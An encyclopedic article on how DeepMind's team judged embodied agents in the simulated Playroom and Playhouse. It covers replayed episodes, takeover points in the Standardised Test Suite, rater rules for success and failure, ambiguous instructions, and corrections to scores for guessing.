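# Human annotation of task success in replayed episodes of interactive embodied agents

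## The simulated household and the two players

Human annotation of task success is a method for testing interactive embodied agents, which are computer programs that control a body in a simulated or real space and take instructions from people in everyday language. An agent acts on an instruction, and a human rater later watches the recording and labels it a success or a failure. The Interactive Agents Team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began using such labels in 2020 for agents in a simulated room. In 2022 it built them into a fixed procedure, the Standardised Test Suite (STS), which puts every agent into the same starting situations and ranks the agents by the share of recordings that raters label as successes.

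*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the procedure with an instruction that one person typed to another in the simulated house: "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". The agent has to find the pillow, carry it to the candles, pick out the correct candle and touch it with the pillow. In one recording the agent does so. In the failures shown beside it, the agent picks up the yellow candle instead of the pillow, and touches the cushion instead of the candle. The rater has to decide which of these attempts did what the person asked, and the instruction is partly ambiguous. "With pillow" presumably names the tool, though it could also describe a yellow candle that has a pillow next to it, and "right of" depends on where one stands.

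The team developed its agents and its ways of judging them over four papers:

- December 2020: *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) introduced the Playroom, a single simulated room, and reported success labels on recordings of agents in it.
- December 2021: Abramson, Ahuja, Brussee and colleagues (2021), in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, moved to the Playhouse, which has several rooms, and presented an agent called MIA.
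- May 2022: *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) set out the STS.
- November 2022: Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained agents on human judgements and used the STS, among other tests, to measure the gain.

### The Playroom and the Playhouse

The Playroom is an L-shaped room in the Unity game engine. Its two longest walls measure between 6 and 10 metres, and the room is at least 4 metres wide throughout. A program generates a new room for every episode, which is one recorded stretch of interaction with its video and text chat. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* specifies that each room gets up to eight shelves, two to four pieces of furniture, two to six small objects on the floor and another two to six on top of the furniture. The small objects come from a stock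 of 23, including a teddy, a rubber duck, a hairdryer and a toy helicopter, and the program picks their colours and sizes at random. The L shape blocks lines of sight, so a player often has to walk round the corner to see what is there. Because the rooms differ, an instruction such as "Lift the blue teddy bear" can be easy in one room and impossible in another.

The Playhouse joins several such rooms, for instance a living room, a pantry and a bathroom, and its layout also changes from episode to episode. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) reports hundreds of recognisable objects.

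Each player, human or program, controls a robot avatar and sees the world from the avatar's position. In the Playroom, people looked around with the mouse, walked with the W, A, S and D keys, and grabbed or dropped objects within reach. The Playhouse also let them rotate, push or pull a held object. The two players talk by typing into a chat panel at the side of the screen.

The agents had nearly the same controls as the human players but saw a much lower-resolution image, 96 by 72 pixels. In the Playroom, they chose 15 actions a second and could write with a vocabulary of about 550 words. MIA, the Playhouse agent, received a new image roughly four times a second and each time chose in advance the eight small movements it would make before the next image.

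### Setter and solver

In every episode, a setter gives an instruction or asks a question, and a solver must carry out the instruction or answer the question. To gather examples of competent behaviour, the team first had people play both roles. The Playroom players were contractors from Google's internal labelling platform. The team seated setters and solvers apart so that they could communicate only through the game, swapped their roles every half hour, and shuffled the pairs every hour. Once the team had trained agents, a person could play the setter with an agent as the solver. The team also trained some agents to play the setter, but the STS tests the solver's behaviour.

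Most setters in the Playroom worked from a prompt, a line of text describing the kind of instruction to invent, which the solver could not see. Given the prompt "Ask the other player to position something relative to something else", one setter typed "take the white robot and place it on the bed". Another prompt called for a question about whether some object existed, and in response a setter in the Playhouse asked whether there was a blue duck in a room without furniture. The team often added a modifier, such as a request to refer to objects by colour or to use negation words, which discouraged setters from simply naming things. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* reports 24 base prompts and up to ten modifiers, though its appendix lists 17 base prompts.

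In free-form episodes, the setter had no such cue and could request nearly any task of the same general kind. One setter told the solver to take any object and "hit the tennis ball off the stool so that it rolls near the clock".

Abramson, Ahuja, Brussee and colleagues chose this mixture as a compromise. They feared that people left to themselves would settle into a few favourite games and skip the simple skills, such as identifying a basic object, that an agent has to learn before it can do anything more elaborate. Full scripts would have required the researchers to foresee every behaviour worth having. Prompts let them control the proportions of counting, lifting, arranging and so on while leaving the words to the setters.

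A Playroom episode held one instruction and lasted at most two minutes. The setter pressed a key to end it, either when satisfied or when certain that the solver had failed. Playhouse episodes ran for five minutes and contained about four instructions, and players spent an average of 39 seconds on each. *Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of two humans playing together. The setter has the solver put a television on a ledge beside an orange pot and place two chairs facing it. The setter then invites the solver to come and watch for a while and asks what is on, and the solver replies, "Trees and pond".

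### How the agents learned

The team started with imitation because an untrained agent moves at random and would have learned almost nothing from feedback alone. If it succeeded once in a thousand attempts, a person would have to watch about a thousand recordings to see one success. Until then, every verdict would be "failure", which gives no information about which behaviour was better.

The main technique, behavioural cloning, trains the agent to copy the human solver by predicting each of the solver's actions. At each moment *t* of a recorded episode, the solver took an action *a*ₜ based on what they had seen and read so far, written *o*≤*t*. The agent is a neural network that assigns a probability π(*a*ₜ | *o*≤*t*) to that action, and training adjusts the network to raise the sum of ln π(*a*ₜ | *o*≤*t*) over the recordings. For the best agents of 2020, the team added a second network,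 trained to distinguish human play from agent play, and rewarded the agent when its behaviour passed for human.

MIA (Multimodal Interactive Agent) used a simpler training method and more complex data. It learned by behavioural cloning from 2.94 years of human play in the Playhouse, with an auxiliary task of judging whether an image and a piece of text belonged together. People then played setter to MIA in real time, without trying to trick it, and judged it successful in over 70% of interactions, which is 75% of the rate that human solvers achieved. The paper's abstract gives this as success "75% of the time", which conflates the two figures.

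Imitation gives every moment of an episode the same weight, whether the human solver was placing the last block on a tower or standing idle, so it does not specifically train an agent to finish the task. In their November 2022 paper, Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues therefore added reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward derived from people's judgements. They had raters browse recorded episodes and mark the moments at which the solver moved closer to its goal or further from it. If the instruction was to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck earned a positive mark and wandering into another room earned a negative one. Raters made over five million marks on 364,690 episodes.

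A further network, the reward model, learned from the marks a score *U* that tends to rise across a positive mark and fall across a negative one. The agent, already trained by imitation, then practised in the simulator on instructions from recorded setters. Its reward at each step was the change in the score, *U*(*x*ₜ₊₁) − *U*(*x*ₜ), where *x*ₜ is the episode up to time *t*. In live play, setters judged the resulting agent successful 89% of the time.

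These marks are easy to confuse with success labels because both come from people watching recordings. The marks apply to particular moments and were used to train the agent, while a success label is a single verdict on a recorded episode, used to test the agent.

### Why no formula defines success

Reinforcement learning in games usually needs no raters, because the rules determine who has won. Abramson and colleagues contrast the questions "Who won this game of Go?" and "What are you looking at?" A short program can answer the first by counting the stones, but nobody knows how to write a program to grade answers to the second, because a good answer depends on the objects in view, the people talking, and even whether one of them is joking. DeepMind's *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, a web post on the 2020 work, makes the same point about the Playroom, where there is no winning or losing.

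Part of the difficulty is that people chose the instructions and worded them in many ways. Although many wordings recurred, the 610,608 Playroom episodes contain 320,144 different setter utterances, and the Playhouse data contain 778,808 different instructions. A programmer who wanted to write a check for every instruction would have to anticipate requests that setters had not yet made.

The vocabulary is harder for a program to check. Real instructions in the November 2022 test set include "What is color of chest which is near me" and "Place the chairs on the floor in a row in the living room". The simulator has the exact position of every chest and chair, so a program could measure the distances, but it has no rule for how close a chest must be to count as near, or how far out of line a chair can stand before the chairs stop forming a row. These limits aren't fixed in English, and people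 adjust them to the size of the room and the purpose of the request. Taking the words as strictly as possible wouldn't help either. DeepMind gives the example of "Put the ball close to the box". A ball inside the box is as close as it can get, but the speaker most likely wanted it beside the box. The team deliberately sought such language, and one of its modifiers told setters to try words like "near", "far", "close to" and "next to".

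A solver can succeed without doing what the setter meant. In one Playroom episode between two people, the setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver went to the table and lifted a blue keyboard there. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* counts the episode as a success because the keyboard matched the instruction, although the setter had presumably meant the aeroplane. A check on whether the solver lifted the intended object would have marked the episode as a failure.

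The paper concludes that no program can check success "in the general case". The team wrote programs to check a handful of very simple instructions, but even then the programmed criterion did not always match people's own sense of having finished. For all other instructions, the team accepted that the standard is subjective and asked people to judge success.

### Four ways to measure an agent

The team used four measures, which differ in how much they ask of people.

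- The log probability of human actions is the quantity ln π(*a*ₜ | *o*≤*t*) from behavioural cloning, computed on human episodes that the team had kept out of training. It shows how well the network predicts what a person did next, and the agent never has to act.
- A scripted probe task is a test whose instruction and success check are both written as a program, for example "Put the X near the Y" with object names filled in. There were six: going somewhere, lifting, positioning, naming a colour, counting, and telling whether an object exists.
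- For labels on recordings, the agent acts as solver while the setter's part comes from an earlier episode, and raters judge the result afterwards. The 2020 paper calls this observational human evaluation, and the STS is its later and more controlled form.
- In live evaluation a human setter interacts with the agent in real time. In 2020 separate raters labelled recordings of these sessions; from 2021 the setters themselves reported whether each interaction had succeeded.

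The team ultimately cared about live evaluation, since it wanted an agent that people can interact with directly. But live evaluation is slow, and no two sessions are alike because each setter thinks up new requests. The first two measures are fast and repeatable, but the team reports that they do not track live evaluation very well. When people label recordings, a human still judges the agent, but no human setter has to be present.

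## How a replayed episode is produced

To be recorded for raters, an agent needs an instruction and a room where that instruction makes sense. DeepMind's team took both from earlier episodes. Its 2020 and 2022 designs differ in when the agent starts to act and in what the setter does after that.

### Setter replay

For the 2020 tests, the team drew human episodes from a set held out of training. The simulator restored the Playroom to its state at the start of an episode, and the setter's avatar then repeated the human setter's recorded movements and typed words. The agent under test played the solver. It controlled its avatar from the start, so it could walk around while the setter explored the room and before the setter posed the task, which had taken human setters 26 seconds on average.

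*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* calls this procedure setter replay and also used it in training. A second agent normally played the setter and made up the instructions, but at first these were impossible to carry out, so the team replayed a human setter in half of the solver's practice episodes.

To test agents as setters, the team replaced the solver with a dummy that did nothing. This worked because a setter finishes its job once it types a valid instruction. Raters only had to check the instruction against the prompt and what the setter had seen in the room.

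A replayed setter repeats its recorded actions whatever the solver does, so the team left two prompts that require the setter to respond to the solver out of the evaluation. In "hand me", the setter has to take hold of the object the solver offers. In "do two things in a row", the setter should wait until the solver has finished the first task before asking for the second.

The setter's avatar could also get in the solver's way, for instance by disturbing objects in the room. The team said this happened in a very small fraction of episodes and could only lower an agent's score. The best agent succeeded in 57.0% of episodes with a replayed setter and 59.0% with a live one. The team suggested that a live setter may notice where the solver is and stay out of its way. If that explains the whole difference, interference lowered the agent's success rate by about two percentage points.

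### The takeover point

In the STS, the agent does not act from the start. Each scenario has a context period, during which the agent only observes, a takeover point, at which it gains control, and a continuation length, which is the time it then has. The candle scenario in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* shows the sequence:

1. Two people play an episode in the Playhouse. The setter types "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". The human solver picks up a pillow and touches the correct candle with it.
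2. The team turns the recording into a scenario by fixing the context period, the takeover point and the continuation length. Here the takeover point comes after the instruction.
3. During the context period, the agent receives the images and text that the human solver received. The software forces the agent's actions to match the human's, whatever the agent would have done itself.
4. At the takeover point, the simulator puts the Playhouse into exactly the state it was in at that moment of the original episode. The replay stops, and the rest of the human solver's actions play no part.
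5. The agent chooses its own actions until the time runs out, while the setter's avatar does nothing. The agent's success with the pillow and its failure with the yellow candle are two such continuations.
6. The software saves the context and the continuation together as a new episode, which raters then label a success or a failure.

Let τ be the takeover point and *L* the continuation length. Before τ, the action *a*ₜ is the human solver's. From τ to τ + *L*, the software draws *a*ₜ from the agent's probabilities π(*a*ₜ | *o*≤*t*), which depend on everything the agent has observed so far. Without the context period, an agent starting at τ would have no memory of the instruction or of the rooms already walked through.

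*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same concern. In some sessions, a second person watched the agent and took over its avatar when it was failing. The software then fed that person's actions to the agent as if they were the agent's own previous actions, to keep its internal picture of the episode consistent.

Forcing the agent through the context also makes comparisons between agents fairer. Under setter replay, one agent might be standing beside the right table when the instruction arrived, while another had wandered away. In the STS, all agents take over from the same position with the same history.

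The takeover point affects what a scenario tests. If the instruction is to "take the ball from the shelf", the agent could take over when the instruction arrives or after the human solver has reached the shelf. With the later point, the agent doesn't have to find the shelf, so the scenario mostly tests whether it can pick out the ball and grasp it.

The continuation length also matters because some scenarios have tight deadlines. The team reviewed 100 STS attempts by human players that raters had marked as failures. In 13 of them, the player had run out of time. A failure label can therefore mean that the solver was too slow, even if it understood the request.

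The agent doesn't have to keep up with a person during the continuation, so it can take longer than real time to choose its actions. Many of the team's agents ran at about half of real-time speed. The largest, with 165 million parameters, was too slow for live evaluation, so the STS was the only one of the two human evaluations the team could use for it.

### Why each agent gets ten attempts

The same agent can succeed at a scenario once and fail at it the next time because the software samples the agent's actions. The simulator's physics also varies slightly from run to run, but the team attributes most of the variation to the sampling. A single continuation of the candle scenario would be weak evidence of whether the agent can usually do it, so the team recorded ten continuations per scenario for each agent and averaged over them. The first set had 160 scenarios, which made 1,600 recordings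 per agent.

The ten attempts also show how consistent an agent is. An agent that passes half of the scenarios every time has the same overall pass rate as one that passes every scenario half of the time, but a person would find them very different to work with. The team found that its better agents succeeded more consistently. For a very poor agent, the share of successes on a scenario roughly indicates how often it succeeds by random guessing.

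A scenario that even good agents rarely complete is probably hard, and one that weak agents also complete is easy. The team could use completion rates to check whether each category contained a range of difficulty.

### Choosing the scenarios

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* describes two ways to build a set of scenarios. Researchers can choose which skills to test, then search recordings for examples or record new ones. This gives them control, but it takes work, and people may rarely ask for those skills in live play. Alternatively, researchers can sort existing recordings by something already known about each one, such as whether the human setter reported a success. This is quick and stays close to what people request, but it only allows groupings that the data support.

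For its first set, the team defined 16 categories, most of them close to the prompts it already used in live evaluation, and looked for ten scenarios in each. Where a category matched a prompt, the team could filter the recordings by that prompt. It had to search more intensively for the others. The scenarios came from a month of prompted episodes between two people. The team had not used any of these episodes for training, so no agent had learned by copying the human solution to a test scenario.

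The team mixed easy and hard scenarios within each category, judging difficulty by intuition from the wording of the instruction, the objects it mentioned and the layout of the rooms. They included easy scenarios to distinguish between weak agents, most of which would have scored close to zero if every scenario had been as intricate as the candle one.

By November 2022, the team wanted a harder test, so it drew 162 scenarios at random from episodes in which people interacting with an agent had been told to make requests they thought it would struggle with. (The appendix numbers the instructions from 0 to 162, which makes 163.) Some of the requests are hard because they describe an object indirectly, such as "Lift the red color object which flies in the air in bedroom". Others involve arranging several objects, such as "Arrange 4 pointy objects in a square shape in the bed room". One request,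 "Eat two fruits which are in pantry room", requires an action that the avatar has no controls for.

Besides difficulty, the two sets differ in their mix of categories and in who the solver was. The first set weighted every category equally because the team had picked ten scenarios for each. The mix in the second depended on what people had asked and on chance, and three of its instructions ask for the colour of a rack. During the context period, the agent under test is forced through a human's actions in the first set and another agent's in the second.

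The team also found candidates for difficult scenarios in sessions where a person took over a failing agent's avatar. The recordings store who was in control at each moment, so the team used the switches from agent to human, each of which marks a point where the agent was doing badly.

### Versions and tags

A fixed set of scenarios gets less useful as agents improve. In May 2022, the team reported that its agents were approaching the average score of human players on the first set. It planned to add scenarios in batches, each forming a new version, and to keep scoring agents on the old versions. If it had changed the set continuously, nobody could have told whether a higher score came from a better agent or from easier scenarios.

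Every scenario has a tag for its category and can have one for its version. Researchers can add their own tags, for example to see how an agent does on a group of scenarios that interests them. They can then break down the overall pass rate by tag without making new recordings.

Scores can also stall because of the mix of scenarios in the set. The team gives the example of agents that improve from 40% to 60% by mastering the easy and medium scenarios, then stop improving because the rest are much harder. An agent might be getting better at these without yet completing any. The remedy is to include enough scenarios of medium difficulty and to treat a plateau as a possible sign that the set needs a new version.

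The November 2022 work shows why it is useful to keep the old scenarios. The team compared agents that had practised with replayed human setters to agents that had practised with a trained setter. Both groups performed equally well on the original scenarios, but the agents that had practised with a trained setter did significantly worse on the harder set. The team also made a separate set of scenarios for tower building, to follow an agent through two rounds of training on that task.

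### What an inactive setter rules out

The setter is idle after the takeover point. In 2020, the software kept replaying the setter's recorded actions, but the team decided against this because those actions were responses to a human solver and are unlikely to make sense once the agent does something else. An idle setter can't knock things over or walk into the solver's path, but it also can't cooperate.

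This rules out any conversation that needs a reply from the setter. Suppose the instruction is "Put the ball in the box" and there are two balls. When the team collected judgements on moments of progress for training, it gave raters this example and told them to mark the question "The white or the red one?" as a good move. In an STS continuation, nobody answers the question, so the agent eventually has to guess, with less time left than if it had guessed immediately. The test therefore gives agents no reason to ask, although people might well prefer an agent that does.

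Handing over an object is also impossible. In the live version, the setter takes the object and holds it. The team acknowledged the problem in May 2022, but the 162 scenarios from November include six instructions that begin with "Hand me" and one that reads "Hand over the plate?". The agent could at best carry the object to the setter and hold it out, and the rater had to decide whether that was enough.

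Two-step tasks work better if the setter gives both steps in one message, such as "Put the paper roll in the bathtub and then lift the soap bar" from the November set. The agent has the whole request before it starts, so the setter never has to judge when the first step is finished. Requests about the setter's position, such as "Stand far from me", also work, and are arguably easier when the setter is idle because it stays in place.

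### Restoring the exact state of the world

Setter replay needs the room's layout at the start of an episode, but the STS has to restore the world partway through, when the players may have moved furniture, filled boxes and walked into other rooms. The team had to write software to save and reload the complete state of the Playhouse, which took more engineering as the Playhouse grew more sophisticated.

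In a physical home, someone would have to return every object to its place and the robot to its exact position before each of the ten attempts. The team considers this likely to be intractable outside simulation, and *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* had already called setter replay impractical for real robots. The STS as published is therefore a method for simulators. Other laboratories would have to build their own version, since DeepMind released neither the Playhouse nor the data and labelling tools.

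### Replacing the missing setter

The team's first proposed remedy is to cut a long interaction into several scenarios of one turn each. The episode in which a solver sets up a television, places two chairs in front of it and then answers a question about what is on could become three scenarios. Each would replay everything the human players had done up to that turn and then test only the agent's next step.

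The weakness is that the agent always starts from a situation that a competent human has prepared. On its own, it might have put the television where the chairs could not face it. Suppose an agent succeeds at each of the three turns 80% of the time when a human has done everything before it. Its score on the scenarios would be 80%. If the turns succeeded or failed independently in a continuous interaction, the agent would complete all three only 0.8³ = 51% of the time. The true figure could be lower, because the team expects agents to act less appropriately once they have departed from what the human did.

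The second proposal is to have a trained agent play the setter after the takeover point, so that the setter can answer questions and accept objects. Training a setter that behaves sensibly is difficult. When the best agent of 2020 played the setter and mentioned an object and its colour, that object was in the room 69% of the time, compared with 87% for human setters. The human figure is below 100% partly because the checking program did not know some of the colour words people used. When the same agent played both roles in an episode, raters judged it successful in both roles in 40% of episodes.

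In the more encouraging experiments of November 2022, agents that had practised with a trained setter did as well in live play as agents that had practised with replayed humans. Their results on the harder scenarios were weaker, possibly because the trained setter's requests were less demanding than those of people trying to challenge an agent. The team considers trained setters hard to build because their instructions must be coherent, feasible and varied.

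In the STS, a human would still give the instruction, and the trained setter would only have to respond to what the solver does next. This is easier than inventing tasks, but the setter's mistakes would count against the solver. If the setter answered "the red one" when the original player had meant the white ball, a rater might mark an agent as a failure even though it did what the setter said.

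In *HODAgent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test an agent that controls a humanoid robot, which guides visitors around places such as showrooms and reception halls. They run the test in simulation, with a language model as the user. The model writes each of the user's lines in response to what the robot has just said and done, so the lines are not a replay.

For each of 164 test cases, Chen and colleagues fix the scene, the two or three places the visitor wants to see, the order of the visits and one of four personalities, such as a visitor in a hurry or one who wants step-by-step guidance. In one case, the visitor asks to see a red-and-white compact car, then a white sports car, then a white sofa, and finally a summary of the tour. Before each line, the language model receives the conversation so far, the status of the robot's actions and the visible state of the scene, but not the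 robot's internal plans.

The rules forbid the visitor to add, skip or reorder goals, or to treat the robot's claim to have arrived as proof. A program checks each of the visitor's lines before the robot receives it. If a line has the wrong format or mentions a place that does not belong to the case, the program sends a prepared sentence instead and keeps the rejected line in the record.

This set-up can test situations that an idle setter cannot create. In one case, the robot was walking to the entrance of a reception hall when the visitor told it to stop and wait until asked to continue. HODAgent stopped, waited and resumed when the visitor asked. A simpler comparison agent kept walking and reached the entrance before the visitor told it to continue. Both robots ended up in the right place, so their final positions alone would not have distinguished them.

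A user that responds to the robot makes the test less controlled than the STS was designed to be. Two robots that behave differently will receive different lines, even though the goals and rules are the same. The language model also samples its wording, so the conversation can change when the same robot repeats the test. Chen and colleagues scored one episode per case, where the STS would have recorded ten, and only 15 of the 164 cases include an interruption. Their logs did not store the model's identity and settings with every call, so they reconstructed these from the configuration files. They plan to repeat the runs, add more interruptions and record versions explicitly.

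## The one question raters answer

Once the software has saved a continuation, a rater watches it and judges whether the solver did what the setter asked. The rater labels the whole recording "success" or "failure", with no separate scores for different aspects of the solver's performance. The label depends on what the rater can see, which moment in the recording counts, and how the rater interprets the instruction.

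### What the rater sees

In 2020, raters used a screen similar to one Cabi and colleagues had used for robot recordings the year before. It showed the episode from the solver's camera. Raters moved through the recording by moving the mouse left or right, so they could jump to the end, go back to check which object the solver had picked up, and skip the walking. Markers on the timeline showed when each player had typed something, and the text appeared on the same screen.

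Raters gave their verdict by drawing a line under the video. In the original design, the height of the line showed how well the player was doing at each moment. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* reports that this took raters a long time, and that the team struggled to get consistent heights across raters and kinds of instruction. The team therefore fixed a height above which the task counted as solved and coloured the region above it green. A rater who judged the episode a success drew a small spike into the green region at the moment of success. The software then reduced the line to a single value, true if the line had entered the green region at any point and false otherwise.

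The team also cut the recordings, because long clips took raters more time and concentration to judge. A clip of a solver began with the setter's instruction and ran for at most 60 seconds. If the solver typed anything, the clip ended five seconds after the first message. The team took both limits from human play, where over 95% of episodes would have fitted within them. But an agent that finished the task 70 seconds after the instruction would fail because the rater never saw it finish, and one that typed "ok" before starting would have only five seconds to do the task.

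The camera view limits what a rater can check. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* lists disagreements about the number of objects among the main sources of ambiguity, since some objects stay out of sight unless the player explores the room. Suppose the setter asks for the number of candles and the agent answers "two" after looking at half of an L-shaped room. A third candle around the corner may never appear in the recording, in which case the rater has no good reason to reject the answer.

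### Which event counts

For the 2020 tests, raters labelled each episode "successful" or "unsuccessful" and marked when each success first occurred. A solver that lifted the wrong toy, put it down and lifted the right one still counted as successful. For typed answers, however, the team counted only the solver's first answer. Otherwise, an agent asked for the colour of a duck could have succeeded every time by typing all ten colours used in the Playroom.

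For the STS, raters place a single marker on each continuation, either at the first moment of success or at the first moment of failure. If the agent fails before it succeeds, the marker goes on the failure. The two rules give different verdicts on some of the same behaviour:

| What the solver does | 2020 rule | 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts the wrong object, then the right one | Success | Failure, if the rater counts the first lift as a failure |
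| Puts the book on the chair, then knocks it off | Success | Success |
| Gives a wrong answer, then corrects it | Failure | Failure |
| Gives the right answer, then changes it to a wrong one | Success | Success |

The 2022 rule makes it harder to succeed by trying everything. Under the 2020 rule, an agent told to touch a particular candle could succeed by touching every object in the room until it reached the right one. But the 2022 rule also gives an agent no credit for noticing and correcting a mistake, which people would presumably value in a helper.

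How much this penalizes an agent depends on when a mistake becomes a failure, which the rule leaves to the rater. Picking up the wrong object could count as a failure in a one-step task but not yet in a longer one. If the instruction is "Lift the purple item in the pantry" and the agent lifts a green one, it has done the requested action to the wrong object, so a rater could reasonably place the marker there. If the instruction is "Put the white book on red chair in living room" and the agent picks up a blue book, a rater might wait to see whether it puts the book down again, since it hasn't put anything anywhere yet.

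Under both rules, an agent that completes the task and then undoes its work still counts as successful. This matters more in a replay than in live play. A live setter in the Playroom usually pressed a key to end the episode once satisfied, which left the solver little time to undo the result. In a replay, nobody pressed the key, so the agent continued until the two minutes were up, although the rater saw only the trimmed clip.

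Raters also have to decide whether the agent ever succeeded. A book that rests on the chair until the agent bumps into it was once in the right place, but one that slides off as soon as the agent lets go arguably never was. When the team reviewed failed human attempts, they treated poor balancing as a mistake by the player, which suggests that an object has to stay put for at least a moment.

### Instructions with two defensible verdicts

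*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists 162 instructions in the setters' own wording, including typing errors. Four of them show how much a rater may have to decide. The verdicts below are an analysis of what a strict and a lenient rater could conclude, not labels the team reported.

"Break the plate on the table?" could refer to a plate on the table or ask the solver to smash a plate against the table. A strict rater would look for a broken plate, so every attempt would fail if plates in the Playhouse can't shatter. A lenient rater could accept an agent that picks up the plate and bangs it on the table, since that is as much as its body allows. The question mark adds a third possibility, that the agent should type "no". A lenient rater might accept this as a sensible reply to an impossible request, while a strict one would say the agent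 had done nothing.

The instruction "Eat two fruits which are in pantry room" has the same difficulty, because the avatar has no control for eating. However, the agent can still get the room, the kind of object and the number right. A lenient rater could pass an agent that goes to the pantry and pretends to eat by lifting an apple and then a pear towards its camera, but still fail one that lifts only one fruit or a bar of soap. Lenient rating would therefore let the scenario test whether the agent understood the words, which strict rating could not do because every agent would get zero.

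The agent can carry out "Arrange 3 objects in ascending order rule in living room", but the instruction doesn't specify what should ascend. Another instruction on the list, "Put three red objects in a row on the floor small to big:", specifies both the property (size) and the shape (a row). Without these details, a strict rater might expect a straight row with clear differences in size, rising from left to right, while a lenient one might accept any three objects whose heights increase in either direction. Three objects of different sizes can stand in a row in six orders, of which one rises from left to right and another from right to left. An agent that placed the objects at random would therefore satisfy the strict rater's order in one attempt out of six and the lenient rater's in one out of three.

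"Hand me violet candle in living area" is a reasonable request, but no agent can fulfil it in the test because the setter is inactive and cannot take the candle. A strict rater would therefore fail every attempt, while a lenient rater would have to accept a substitute for the handover, such as the agent standing within reach and holding out the candle. Dropping the candle at the setter's feet would be a good response to "Bring me", but it is less clear whether it should count for "Hand me". Raters could also disagree about "violet", since the team found that raters and players sometimes differed over shades.

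Each scenario contributes ten of an agent's 1,620 continuations, so a rater who failed all ten when another would have passed them would lower the agent's pass rate by 0.6 percentage points. Four such scenarios would lower it by 2.5 points, enough to reorder two agents with similar scores if strict raters happened to see one agent's recordings and lenient raters the other's. If every rater were equally strict, the order would stay the same, but the impossible scenarios would lower the highest score any agent could reach.

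Some of DeepMind's raters were strict. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* describes raters who rejected a row or a shape because a potted plant in it was lying on its side. Others penalised a solver for typing in the chat when the task didn't require it. Such a rater might also fail an agent for explaining that it cannot eat fruit.

### What one verdict leaves out

A label with two possible values carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when both values are equally likely. If *p* is the agent's pass rate, the average information per label in bits is

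H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The entropy of a pass/fail verdict, H(*p*), depends on the pass rate *p* and is 1 bit when *p* is 50%. Raters judged human solvers in the Playroom successful in 93% of instruction-following episodes, which gives 0.37 bits. H(*p*) approaches zero when nearly every episode is a failure, so an untrained agent would have learned little from verdicts on its own episodes.

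The label therefore leaves out most of what happens in a recording, including several things that a person sharing a house with the agent would care about. An agent that knocks a lamp and two mugs off the table on its way to the white book gets the same label as one that walks around them, because raters are asked only whether the book is on the red chair. An agent that drops the book four times and succeeds on the fifth attempt can also pass, unless the rater counts a drop as the first failure.

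Failures differ just as much. The agent that touched a cushion with the yellow candle was at least right to touch one thing with another and to involve a yellow candle, yet it gets the same mark as an agent that stands still for the whole continuation. The team wrote in 2020 that when its best agent failed, it often did something "close" to what the setter had asked, which the labels could not show.

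Averaging over ten attempts doesn't restore this partial credit. Suppose the instruction is to put three objects in a row. An agent that places two correctly every time but never manages the third has a pass rate of zero. Another agent that ignores the instruction nine times and makes a perfect row once scores 10%, although the first is arguably closer to having the skill.

### Guessing and the agent that could not see

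The success label also doesn't record how the agent arrived at a correct result. The team trained a version of MIA without any visual input and ran it on the STS. It did reasonably well on questions and failed almost completely on instructions. The team attributes its success on questions to the agent having learned which answers were common in the training data, and to some questions having few possible answers. An agent that cannot see a room can still guess "yes" when asked whether it contains a musical instrument, but it can't go to the pantry and lift a boat by guessing.

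A similar agent without vision had done much worse in 2020, succeeding as solver in 2.3% of episodes, including those with questions. The mix of questions may explain part of the difference. In the Playroom recordings, about 6% of the questions came from the prompt to ask whether something existed, which is a yes-or-no question. By November 2022, five of the ten question prompts in the Playhouse led to questions with a yes-or-no answer or a choice between two or three answers, such as "larger", "smaller" and "the same size".

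The team left a statistic that penalises guessing to future work. One standard correction starts from a simple model. Suppose the agent knows the answer with probability *k* and otherwise guesses, with a probability *g* of guessing correctly. Its pass rate is then *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, and solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*p* − *g*)/(1 − *g*).

For yes/no questions where both answers are equally common, *g* is 0.5. A pass rate of 80% becomes (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 60%, and a pass rate of 50% becomes zero. If a question has ten equally likely colours as answers, *g* is 0.1 and a pass rate of 80% falls only to 78%. How often each answer is correct matters as much as the number of answers. If "yes" is correct 70% of the time, an agent that always says "yes" passes 70% of the questions, and a pass rate of 80% falls to 33% after correction.

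Within one category, the correction leaves the order of the agents unchanged, because it subtracts the same amount from every score and divides by the same number. It can change the order when a test combines categories. For example, a test might be half instructions, where guessing never works, and half yes/no questions. The first agent passes 50% of the instructions and 90% of the questions, for an overall score of 70%. The second passes 64% and 80%, for 72%, and ranks higher. The correction lowers their question scores to 80% and 60% and their overall scores to 65% and 62%, so the first agent now ranks higher.

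To apply this to the STS, the team would need a value of *g* for each category. The pass rate of the agent without vision could serve as an estimate, since it includes any gain from knowing the common answers. If that agent passed 60% of a category and another agent passed 75%, the second agent's corrected score would be (0.75 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 37.5%. This assumes that the second agent guesses as well as the first when it does not know the answer, which may be wrong.

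Running each scenario ten times exposes an agent that answers "yes" or "no" at random, because it would be right all ten times in only one scenario out of 1,024. But an agent that always says "yes" is right all ten times whenever "yes" is correct, and looks perfectly consistent.

An agent can also succeed by luck. A Playroom contained between 4 and 12 small objects. If only one matched the instruction, an agent that could find and lift objects but ignored the instruction would pick the right one between 8% and 25% of the time. In an early experiment, the team told agents to put a particular object on the bed, and the simplest agent's success rate suggested that it was carrying objects there at random.

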